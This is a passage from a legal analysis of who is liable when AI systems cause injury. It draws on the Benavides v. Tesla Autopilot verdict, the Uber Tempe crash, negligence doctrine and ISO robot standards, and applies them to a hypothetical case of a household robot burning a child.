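On the warnings claim, Tesla argued that everyone already knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obviously dangerous, and held that reasonable people could disagree. McGee had called Autopilot a "copilot". He accepted that he was in charge of the car, but thought the system would help him avoid crashes.

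The car had displayed messages telling him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom held that these were closer to instructions than to warnings, because they did not mention what could happen if he disobeyed. Florida courts expect a warning to mention the danger, such as serious injury or death. The owner's manual did contain many such references, and Bloom said that they appeared "accurate, clear, and unambiguous".

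McGee had not read the manual. In Florida this usually defeats a claim that the warnings were inadequate, since better wording would have made no difference to someone who never read them. An exception applies if the maker's own choices kept the user from reading the warnings. Cummings testified that the electronic manual was hard to access, so Bloom left the matter to the jury.

In version C of the pan case, the on-screen message counts as a warning under Bloom's approach because it told the owner that switching off the safety function could cause burns. A message that said only "keep this function on" probably would not count. In versions A and B, a sentence about occasional misreadings, placed deep in an electronic manual, would give the robot company only limited protection.

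### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, although McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. Reports of the damages differ because some give the whole loss and others only Tesla's part. The law firm Hanson Bridgett lists the whole loss as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on CarComplaints, gives Tesla's part of each amount, and its figures are consistent with Hanson Bridgett's.

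| | Whole loss | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Total Tesla must pay | – | $242.57 million |

Tesla's court papers list the compensation as $42.3 million rather than $42.57 million. More than four fifths of the total is punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, not to compensate the victim.

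Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, order a new trial or reduce the award. It argued that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that tests of the most advanced cars of 2019 showed that none could have avoided a crash at his speed. Moore and Cummings had never identified a car from that year with all the features they wanted. Moore had also testified, unprompted, that he drove a Model S and thought it was the best car he had ever had.

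The company also objected that the jury had heard about Elon Musk's predictions, other crashes, and how Tesla handled the data from McGee's car. Bloom had found before the trial that Tesla had not withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, but the plaintiffs' lawyers still presented the handling of the data as a cover-up. Tesla noted that the jury had valued Angulo's injuries at $16 million more than his own lawyers had requested.

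Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and the court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

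Several groups filed briefs for Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), joined by trade groups for insurers and technology companies, argues that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect a car to restrict where they used Autopilot or to watch them with a camera. It adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake when nothing is there and cause a crash behind it. Florida law judges a product by the technology available when the company made it. The Chamber says companies will stop adding safety features if adding one makes them liable for leaving out others.

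Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more narrowly that a jury that blamed mainly the driver had no basis for punishing Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment. If it doesn't, they ask it to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, or about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

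The argument that no car of 2019 would have stopped is a good answer to the claim about braking, but it does not answer the claim about unsuitable roads. Tesla could have prevented that misuse with software that kept Autopilot from starting on Card Sound Road, even if the brakes could not recognize a parked Tahoe. Super Cruise is evidence that a carmaker could build such software. The Chamber's description of Autopilot as a safety technology is also open to doubt, since Tesla's manual said the cruise control was for "driving comfort and convenience". The uncertainty about what McGee would have done without Autopilot is a more serious problem for the verdict.

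### Cases that Tesla won or settled

State juries had sided with Tesla twice before. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, whose Model S had swerved into a curb on a city street while on Autopilot. That October, a jury in Riverside, California, rejected claims over a crash that killed a driver, Micah Lee, and injured his two passengers. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the Riverside case as the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot and notes that the driver had been drinking. The Riverside jurors decided whether the car had a manufacturing defect, the claim Bloom later dismissed in *Benavides*.

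In February 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*, a Florida appeals court refused to let a plaintiff seek punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, because the evidence indicated that the system was "state-of-the-art" and met industry standards. Bloom declined to follow that ruling in *Benavides*, saying that the plaintiffs before her had evidence missing in *Banner*, including proof that other manufacturers had avoided the danger. Tesla argues on appeal that the two cases are practically the same, so the Eleventh Circuit may have to choose between the two rulings.

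It probably helped the plaintiffs in *Benavides* that the victims were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver whom the jury found 67% responsible would have recovered nothing. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and had done nothing wrong, and the burned child in the pan case is in the same position.

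Since the verdict, Tesla has settled several cases. One concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in February 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot at about 70 mph, hit a fire truck blocking a lane of a California freeway. His brother, in the passenger seat, was seriously injured. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the parties settled in September 2026, before a jury could hear the case, and kept the terms confidential. Tesla had also settled a case in June over a pedestrian's death involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system. The same report puts the total claims against Tesla over the two systems at up to $14.5 billion.

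In the Mendoza case, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in 2025 that the name "Autopilot" was itself misleading and that the plaintiffs could sue over Musk's public statements. The Chinese report attributes the settlement to this ruling, which is plausible but hard to check because the settlement terms are secret.

Families have good reason to settle. The Benavides case took more than four years to reach a verdict, and Tesla is still appealing. But a settlement sets no precedent. No judge decides whether the design was defective, no appeals court reviews the case, and the company's test data usually stay private. A pretrial ruling such as Chhabria's still stands, though it does not bind other judges. Settlements also make jury verdicts a poor sample of all the accidents, since a company can take a case with a drunk driver to trial and settle one with a sympathetic victim.

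An Eleventh Circuit decision in *Benavides* would carry more weight than any of these, but it would also be limited, because the court would be interpreting Florida law, on which Florida's state courts have final authority.

### A car accused of driving carelessly

*Nilsson v. General Motors* (2018) took a different approach. Oscar Nilsson was riding his motorcycle in San Francisco in December 2017 when a Chevrolet Bolt began to change lanes. A General Motors subsidiary was testing the car in self-driving mode, with a backup driver at the wheel. As Nilsson moved forward to pass, the car returned to its lane and knocked him down.

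Nilsson sued General Motors for negligence, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. He could instead have alleged a defect and looked for a safer design. General Motors accepted in its answer that the car had to drive with reasonable care but blamed Nilsson for passing before it was safe. The parties settled within months, so no court decided whether a car can be negligent.

The approach is attractive because jurors know what careful driving looks like. They would compare the car's lane change with what a competent driver would have done, without needing the software explained. In the pan case, they could ask what a sensible kitchen helper would have done. That would help the family most in version B, where the consumer expectations test is hardest to meet, because jurors wouldn't need to know anything about heat sensors.

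A car is not a legal person and cannot pay damages, so someone else has to answer for its driving, as an employer answers for an employee. In the San Francisco case, that party was easy to identify, because General Motors and its subsidiary had built the car and put it on the road. But a household robot works for its owner. If courts treated it like an employee, the companies could argue that the owner is the employer, and the owner might have to pay the damages.

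### Who took the blame in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that Uber's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded its record of her previous movements, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled that system whenever Uber's computer was driving.

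The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but investigators concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber for poor safety planning and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention when a machine does most of the driving. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

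In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors charged no one else. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and no civil court examined its software.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in complex automated systems, the nearest human is often a "moral crumple zone" who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. This can happen even when that person had little control. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The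 autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, had only minutes to make sense of confusing readings. Public accounts focused on their errors.

Elish describes where blame tends to go, but the nearest human may still deserve much of it. Vasquez was not doing her one job, and McGee admitted that he was not doing his. Elish's argument is most useful as a reason to look further back, at who gave a person the dull job of watching a machine that is nearly always right. The jury in *Benavides* did this when it put most of the blame on the driver but held Tesla responsible for a third.

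The owner is the nearest human in the pan case. In version B, people will say that the owner should have spoken more clearly, and in version C, that nobody should switch off a safety function. Both criticisms have some merit. In version A, the owner's words were clear, and it is hard to see what else the owner should have said.

### How far the comparison with robots holds

A Level 2 driver is supposed to supervise the car. McGee had agreed to keep his hands on the wheel, and the parties accepted that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash. The owner of a kitchen robot gives an order and goes back to chopping onions, because the robot is meant to free them for other work. That owner is more like a passenger who gives a driverless taxi an address. The defence that the user should have been watching is therefore weaker in versions A and B than it was in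 the Card Sound Road case.

Causation is also simpler with the robot. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had to persuade the jury that Autopilot changed how McGee behaved. In the pan case, the robot itself carried the pan to the bench. If the Eleventh Circuit reverses the verdict because nobody can know what McGee would have done without Autopilot, the decision may do little to weaken a family's lawsuit over a robot.

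An integrator could try to make its customers supervisors by telling them in the manual to watch every movement. *Benavides* suggests that this would not settle the question of liability. Tesla's manual told drivers to pay attention, but its records showed that McGee repeatedly did not, and the lockout took only moments to clear. A robot company whose logs show owners leaving the room after each order would be in a similar position. Version C is the least favourable to the family because the owner deliberately overrode a limit, as McGee did by keeping his foot on the accelerator.

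Roads are also easier to categorize than rooms. Tesla's manual listed the kinds of road that suited Autopilot's steering, and maps show which roads those are, so the plaintiffs could describe the missing restriction in a sentence. A kitchen has no such categories, because the same bench may be a good place for a pan in the morning and a dangerous one when a toddler visits in the afternoon. The companies could restrict the robot by task instead, but the family would have to work out that restriction itself.

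Traffic law also specifies what a car should do. Nobody in *Benavides* disputed that a car should stop at a stop sign. The instruction "Put the pan on the back burner" is almost as definite, but no comparable rule defines "out of the way". The car cases therefore support the family more strongly in version A than in version B.

Evidence of what the machine detected may be harder to get from a robot than from a car. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* could show jurors a video, marked with the car's detections, in which the car detected the Tahoe and kept going. A robot planner's log might include a similar entry listing a hot pan and a child, but a vision-language-action model may leave no record that is as easy to read.

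Tesla made the car, wrote the software, collected the data and did the advertising. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently, because the systems depend on each other in ways that are hard to trace. Tesla was responsible for both systems, so the plaintiffs did not need her to know. If a model developer had supplied one system and an integrator the other, each could have blamed the other's part. The Uber car is a better comparison for that arrangement, since it combined Volvo's vehicle with Uber's software, and Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

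The resemblance is closest in marketing. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla had released a video stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Musk had said that Autopilot was already safer than human drivers. Federal safety regulators later found the name misleading. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself, which is only 7% but would still be a lot of people on the road.

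McGee said that Musk's statements had not affected his decision to buy the car. Bloom held that this did not matter to whether the danger was obvious, because the test is what a reasonable person would have understood. But she dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation because Benavides Leon and Angulo had never relied on anything Tesla said. A visiting child has not relied on a robot advertisement either, so the family in the pan case would probably lose that claim too. The family could still use the advertisements to argue that the warnings were inadequate or that buyers expected a safer robot.

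Model developers have so far been more careful than Musk, and Google DeepMind publishes its robot models' known risks. But the integrator writes the advertisements for the finished robot and has a strong incentive to promise that customers can simply talk to the robot. If the integrator makes that promise after reading the developer's list of risks, the family's lawyer will want to show the jury both the advertisement and the list as evidence that the integrator knew the risks.

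## Negligence by developers, integrators and users

What a company knew matters more in negligence than in product liability, and an advertisement that contradicts a list of known risks helps show what it knew. Negligence also covers people whom product liability does not. The owner of a household robot is not its seller, so anyone who blames the owner for an accident has to show that the owner was careless.

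### The four elements

Negligence has four elements: duty, breach, causation and harm. Lawfare notes that states word them differently. The injured person must prove that the claim is more likely than not to be true. In the pan case, harm is beyond dispute because the child has a serious burn.

Duty means the law required the defendant to take care for the safety of people like the victim. An integrator that sells a cooking robot owes this duty to people in the kitchen, and a host owes it to a guest's child. Whether the model developer owes it is less certain, because the developer may not know the robot exists.

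The fullest recent discussion of the developer's duty is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which explains how existing English law applies to AI. The Taskforce, a legal initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, published the final version in July 2026 (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

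Tom Whittaker, a lawyer in the statement's expert group, summarizes the statement for his firm in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* He reports that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for harm. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely in most circumstances to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. But Mandagere (2026) writes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that such a developer may owe a duty where a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm.

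On this approach, a company that trains a vision-language-action model for household robots could hardly deny that it owes a duty, because people use household robots around stoves. A chatbot company has a better argument against owing a duty when an integrator has turned its model into a robot's planner. That argument is getting weaker as general-purpose models become good at running robots and their developers learn that customers use them this way.

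### Hand's formula

Breach means falling short of reasonable care, and American lawyers often explain it with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while the employee in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, cites the case for a rule that balances the burden of a further precaution against the probability and gravity of an injury. In Hand's notation, leaving out a precaution is careless if

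B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only some of the accidents, P is the part of the probability that it would remove.

The negligence test is close to the risk-utility comparison, and the invented figures for the robot fleet apply here too. A rule that stops the arm from setting hot objects down below counter height cost $250,000 in its first year and saved $720,000, so an integrator that left it out would look careless, in addition to having sold a defective robot.

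The formula can give different results for different people because they have different information. Across the invented fleet, the average expected loss is 4 cents per hot object. Suppose that all the victims are small children, and that a small child is in the house for one hot object in a hundred. The expected loss is then $4 for each of those objects and zero for the rest. The integrator cannot tell when a small child is in the house, but the owner can. A two-second glance to see where the robot has put the pan takes about a cent's worth of the owner's time, which is worthwhile when a small child is visiting but not when nobody else is at home.

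The formula has serious limits. Jurors rarely hear it, since judges usually just tell them to consider what a reasonable person would have done. It requires a dollar value for a child's scars, and it treats a dollar of the company's costs as equal to a dollar of the child's injury, which many people reject. It also depends on P, the probability of harm, which a company that has never tested its robot doesn't know. Courts therefore ask what the company should have known, so it can't defend itself by claiming ignorance of a risk that a cheap test would have revealed.

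### Conduct and product

Negligence concerns what people did, while product liability concerns the product they sold. In design cases the two often lead to the same result, because a jury that finds the height rule worth its cost will usually conclude that the robot needed it and that a careful company would have included it.

Defect and negligence do not always occur together. Suppose an integrator checks every model file before shipping, but one file becomes corrupted anyway. The robot has a manufacturing defect, although the integrator was not careless. Now suppose another integrator sells a robot that was as safe as anyone could make it at the time, then ignores 200 complaints about pans on benches. The family might fail to prove that the robot was defective when sold but still prove that the integrator was careless afterwards.

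This flexibility is one reason Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some qualifications, as the main legal basis for claims about general-purpose models. But to prove negligence, the family needs evidence of what happened inside the company, such as test reports and emails about whether to delay a launch.

### What care means for the companies

American courts may eventually take guidance from the American Law Institute, whose council approved its AI liability project in October 2024. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. The Institute usually restates what courts have already decided, but it quotes Geistfeld, who is drafting the project with Ramakrishnan, as saying that AI has produced too few cases to restate. They are therefore drafting principles instead. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a summary of an interview with Geistfeld, lists testing,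 monitoring and guardrails among the duties under discussion.

The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* is still in development. Its listed participants include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with many judges and professors. One of the judges sits on the Eleventh Circuit, which is now considering Tesla's appeal in *Benavides*.

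A careful model developer first tests whether the model still acts correctly when an instruction is reworded, and whether it acts differently when the task changes. The developer should then tell integrators the results. A model card that only lists misreadings as a risk is better than no warning, but an integrator can do little with it. If the card gave failure rates for unfamiliar object names, the integrator would know to test "hob" as well as "burner".

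How much a developer can monitor depends on how it supplies the model. A developer that runs its model online may receive the instructions and can look for patterns of failure, while one whose model runs on the robot may learn of an accident only if someone reports it. Terms of use that forbid safety-critical work are some evidence of care, but they count for less if the developer keeps supplying a customer that it knows sells cooking robots.

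The integrator has more to do because it knows the setting. It should test the robot in a realistic kitchen, using instructions from ordinary people instead of engineers, and repeat the tests whenever it retrains or replaces the model. It should also fit a safety layer suited to the kitchen's hazards.

Some integrators also employ people to operate robots remotely. Whittaker explains that under English law an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrongful use of AI, but nobody can be liable in this way for the AI itself, because it is not a legal person. If a remote operator carelessly put the pan on the bench, the family could therefore rely on that mistake alone, but if the model did it, they would have to show that one of the company's own decisions was careless.

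### What care means for the user

Whittaker reports that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The user of a household robot should give reasonably clear instructions, heed warnings and keep some watch on what the robot does, but it is hard to decide how much watching is reasonable.

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that negligence makes sense only if more care could have prevented the harm. He writes about tools that advise people, such as diagnostic software, not robots that act alone. A doctor often cannot tell whether a surprising diagnosis from the software is a discovery or a mistake. Selbst argues that if it was reasonable to use the software, holding her liable for an error that no human could detect would amount to strict liability. He expects injured people to lose such cases regularly unless legislators require AI that people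 can understand.

A kitchen robot is an easier case. Selbst contrasts software that finds patterns beyond human understanding with software that copies a human ability, such as recognizing a bus, where anyone can see a mistake. Likewise, anyone who looks can see that a pan is on a bench. But the owner cannot predict the mistake, so the owner can take care mainly by checking afterwards and by deciding whether to use the robot at all while a toddler is in the room.

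People are also bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs them. According to Selbst, courts can either demand exceptional attention from anyone who uses such a machine or accept what an average person manages, which leaves more victims without compensation from the user. Htin observes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that regulators instinctively turn to human oversight when a system is opaque. Constant supervision seems too much to require for a household robot, but it seems reasonable to expect a glance from an owner who knows that a hot pan and a small child are in the same room.

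Users' experience with a system changes what care is reasonable. Selbst cites a study of a sepsis detection system at Duke University's hospitals, where staff gradually developed an intuitive sense of how the system worked. Similarly, a jury could expect an owner who has twice found that the robot left a pan on the bench to check the third time.

### Robot safety standards

Published standards are common evidence of what a careful company does. According to Mandagere, the UK statement calls industry guidance and expert evidence a "useful yardstick". The best-known robot standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but in 2026 they were poorly suited to household robots.

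| Standard | Robots covered | Status in mid-2026 | A cooking robot at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their integration | Published | Excluded |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots, including mobile servant robots | In force | Probably covered |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in homes and businesses | Final draft awaiting approval | Probably covered |
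| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots, including legged ones | Committee draft | Not covered |

The industrial standard is the most detailed. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) has chapters on assessing risks, limiting a robot's movement and force, checking the finished machine, and writing its warnings and instructions. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* also lists cybersecurity and a method for measuring an arm's maximum force in the new edition. Part 2 is for integrators and covers misuse they can reasonably foresee. Both parts exclude consumer products, so a company integrating a household robot has no obligation to follow them. The family could still ask why a company would limit an arm's movement around trained adults in a factory but not around children in a kitchen.

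ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) fits a kitchen robot better, but it was published before companies sold robots that run on language models. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* will replace it. Work on humanoids began because no existing standard dealt with industrial robots that must actively balance. So far it has produced ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which doesn't cover robots used outside industrial settings.

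A company that follows the relevant standard has good evidence of care, though not a complete defence. A standard is usually a minimum, and its drafters may not have considered the hazard that caused the injury. The main chapters of ISO 10218-1 have headings for heat and fire, loss of power and cybersecurity, but none for misunderstanding ordinary language.

An entire industry can also be negligent. Abbott cites *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which the Supreme Court of Washington held that following their profession's custom did not protect eye doctors who had failed to test a patient for glaucoma. Courts usually defer more to doctors than to manufacturers, so even if no maker of household robots tested for misread instructions, a court could still decide that all of them should have.

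### Must a firm foresee the particular misreading?

Selbst explains that courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, risk and victim, not exactly how the accident happened. The integrator will argue that nobody could have predicted that a robot told to "put the pan on the back burner" would move a pan to a bench. That is probably true, but the law does not require the integrator to have foreseen that specific error.

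Selbst uses AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, to distinguish two kinds of unpredictability. One of its moves was so strange that an expert took it for a mistake, but the program was still playing Go. Phoning in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been unpredictable in a different sense. A robot that puts a hot pan in the wrong place is unpredictable only in the first sense. Burns are a well-known danger of hot pans, children are often in kitchens, and published tests have shown that robots misread instructions.

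Other accidents would be harder to foresee. Selbst discusses an example by Ryan Calo, another law professor, in which a hybrid car learns that it runs more efficiently with a full battery. It runs its engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill the household. Selbst considers this unrealistic for machines with a single purpose, but accepts that foreseeing the kind of harm could become a problem as AI takes on more kinds of task. A household robot that will attempt any chore is much closer to posing that problem than a car is.

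English law may be less favourable to the family. Mandagere reports that under the UK statement a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it genuinely difficult to predict how the system failed. The result seems to depend on which precaution the family says was missing. If they argue that the developer should have trained the model on the phrase "back burner", the developer can answer that it had no reason to single out that phrase. The integrator can't use that answer if the family argues that it should have fitted a height rule, because the rule works whatever the robot has misread. The integrator needed to foresee only that the robot would sometimes misread instructions about hot things.

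*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the *Journal of Tort Law*, would do more to help injured people. It argues that AI is opaque partly because developers chose accuracy and efficiency over models that people can interpret, so developers should not benefit when nobody can trace a failure. Under its proposal, courts would use clear categories to establish that a developer owes a duty, but would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and causation. This would help most in claims against a developer far removed from the accident. It is hardly needed against the integrator in the pan case.

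### Is "may misunderstand instructions" a warning?

A company can also be negligent by failing to warn of a danger. The family must show that the company knew or should have known of the danger, that a reasonable company would have warned of it, and that a better warning would probably have prevented the burn. The claim for inadequate warnings in American product liability law works in nearly the same way, since it also depends on what was reasonable.

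Suppose the manual says, "The robot may misunderstand instructions." This is true, but it gives the owner almost nothing to act on, because it leaves out when misreadings are likely and what to do about them. It also does not mention burns, so an owner might reasonably take it to mean that the robot will sometimes fetch the wrong cup. Under the judge's approach in *Benavides*, that omission makes it hardly a warning.

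A more useful warning would say that the robot may leave hot pans within a child's reach, even when told to put them on the stove, and that the owner should check where each pan is before turning away. The company could print this on the robot, or have the robot say it aloud the first time it picks up something hot. Such a warning would work because it makes the product sound dangerous, and a company might resist it for the same reason.

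Adding warnings can make them less effective. Selbst describes "alert fatigue" among doctors whose software warns them about drug interactions so often that they ignore the warnings or switch them off. The software records this, and a patient's lawyer can later use the record against the doctor. A family would likewise ignore or switch off warnings from a robot that announced danger every time it touched a warm plate. Warnings probably work best when they are rare, specific and given at the moment of danger.

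Under the Third Restatement, a company generally cannot rely on even a good warning if it could reasonably have designed the danger out. The Restatement also includes a duty to warn after the sale in some circumstances. That duty could matter a great deal for robots, because a maker that can send a software update overnight can send a warning just as quickly.

The developer normally warns the integrator, which then decides what to tell the owner. This warning may be enough if the integrator can act on it. In an example Mandagere takes from the UK statement, the developer of software for reading medical scans may owe a duty if it should have known that the software's errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to detect. Similarly, a model developer may owe a duty if it knew of misreadings that an integrator would struggle to find in testing.

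### Proving that care would have helped

The family must show both that a company skipped its tests and that reasonable testing would have revealed the problem and led to a change that prevented the burn. Whether testing would have done so depends heavily on how often the robot makes the mistake.

If the robot wrongly carries the pan to the bench in 80% of trials, five trials would almost certainly reveal the problem, since the chance of five correct runs is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If it makes the mistake once in 1,000 trials, 500 trials would have only a 39% chance of revealing it, and the company would need almost 700 for an even chance. If the misreading is rare, the family would therefore do better to argue that the company should have fitted a safety layer than that it should have tested more.

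In England, missing records can help the family. Mandagere explains that courts there may view a claimant's evidence favourably where the defendant's own breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. If a developer should have recorded the robot's inputs and did not, a judge could resolve the doubt against the developer. According to the UK statement, experts can also fill gaps in the evidence by experiment, as the trials in the rebuilt kitchen would.

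The companies might argue that the robot's unpredictable choice broke the link between their carelessness and the burn. The UK statement compares an autonomous AI with a child, according to Mandagere. Someone who carelessly leaves matches with a child is usually still liable even though the child decided to strike one. By the same reasoning, a company that sends an unreliable robot into a kitchen could not escape liability by blaming the robot.

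### Judging the robot like a person

Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, proposes that courts ask whether the machine itself acted as a reasonable person would have, the question Oscar Nilsson's lawsuit raised. He would apply this test only to machines that decide for themselves how to do a task, such as a self-driving car given only a destination. The supplier would pay, not the user, which avoids the risk of a court treating a household robot as its owner's employee.

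As a concession to suppliers, Abbott would apply negligence instead of strict liability if a supplier could prove its machine was safer than a reasonable person. This would give suppliers a reason to sell safer machines. Later, once machines are clearly safer than people and practical to use, he would hold people to the machines' standard.

For misreadings, the concession may be smaller than it looks. A reasonable helper told to "put the pan on the back burner" would put it there. Selbst, drawing on the legal scholar Mark Grady, notes that under negligence law even a momentary lapse makes an otherwise careful person liable. If courts applied the same rule to robots, the supplier would be liable for version A however good the robot's overall record.

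Diamantis's *Reasonable AI* (2025) avoids this by comparing injury rates. An AI system would be negligent if it injured people more often than the average for all humans and AI systems doing the same work. In the earlier invented comparison, people injured ten others for every two injured by robots doing the same work. If people and robots each do half the work, the average is six, so a worse robot that injures five would not be negligent. Once the better robots do nine tenths of the work, the average falls to 2.8 and the worse robot would be negligent. The standard rises as robots improve, but a child burned by the better robot would receive no compensation under this test, even if the robot ignored a clear instruction.

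No court has adopted either proposal. Lavy, Munden and colleagues consulted Abbott, among other experts, on the UK statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, but they look for a careless person or company behind the machine. American courts will probably start by doing the same.

### Negligence in the pan case

In version A, the owner gave a clear instruction and had no particular reason to doubt the robot, so a jury would probably not find the owner careless. The integrator is the obvious defendant. The family has a strong claim if the integrator never tested ordinary kitchen instructions with hot pans, or sold the robot for cooking without a safety layer suited to heat. The developer's position depends on what it knew and what it told the integrator. If it had published its failure rates and recommended a separate safety layer, it could argue that it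 had taken reasonable care. The family could still lose the negligence claim, and have to rely on product liability, if the misreading was very rare and the integrator had tested thoroughly and had a good reason for leaving out the height rule.

In version B, the family has an easier case in negligence than under the consumer expectations test. The jury can ask whether a careful integrator would have prepared for vague requests about hot objects, without deciding whether the robot misread "out of the way". The integrator could have made the robot ask, or return hot pans to the stove when in doubt. The owner is more exposed to liability than in version A, because an owner who knew that a toddler was in the house, gave a vague order about a hot pan and did not look to see where it went may also have been careless. A jury could blame both the integrator and the owner, and would then have to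 divide the loss between them.

In version C, the owner is the easiest person to blame. The warning mentioned burns, the function took seconds to switch back on, and the owner knew that a child was visiting. But the owner's carelessness would not excuse any carelessness by the integrator. The child did nothing wrong, so a court would not reduce the child's damages as it might if the owner had been burned. In a similar example from Mishcon de Reya, a driver who follows an AI planner's route despite knowing that it is hazardous would probably receive less for any injury.

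The integrator's best evidence is that it fitted the right safety layer and warned people not to switch it off. The family's best reply would be integrator records showing that half of all owners had switched the layer off within a month because it kept stopping the robot from putting warm plates on the dining table. The integrator would then have known that half its customers were without their main protection against burns. A careful integrator would have made the layer less of a nuisance or made it switch itself back on.

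## Dividing responsibility among developer, integrator and user

In version C of the pan case, the model misread a plain instruction, the integrator sold a safety function that was easy to switch off, and the owner switched it off. The family can sue all three, and each can blame the other two. In *AI Product Liability* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates expects plaintiffs to test claims against both the company that brands and deploys an AI system and the one that trained the model. Courts have dealt for decades with factory robots built by several companies, so most of the rules for dividing responsibility already exist.

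### The component supplier rule

A language model inside a robot is a component, like a motor or a camera. Section 5 of the Third Restatement makes the seller of a component liable if the component is defective and the defect causes the injury. The seller is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the injury.

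The Tennessee Supreme Court's decision in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001) shows how the rule works. Komatsu sold metal presses to a microwave-oven factory in Memphis. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line if anything breaks it. Another company, Orii, designed the line's layout to the factory's specifications. The layout put a robotic unloader in the path of the last press's beam, so the factory had to switch off that curtain to run the line. McArthur Davis reached through the disabled curtain to remove a scrap of metal. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand.

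Orii settled, and a federal trial judge ruled for Komatsu because the presses were safe when they left its factory. The federal appeals court asked Tennessee's highest court whether state law protected component suppliers in this way. The Tennessee court said it did and adopted section 5, finding that every court to consider such a rule had accepted it. Without the rule, suppliers would have to hire experts to check machines they had no role in designing.

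### Is a general-purpose model like a raw material?

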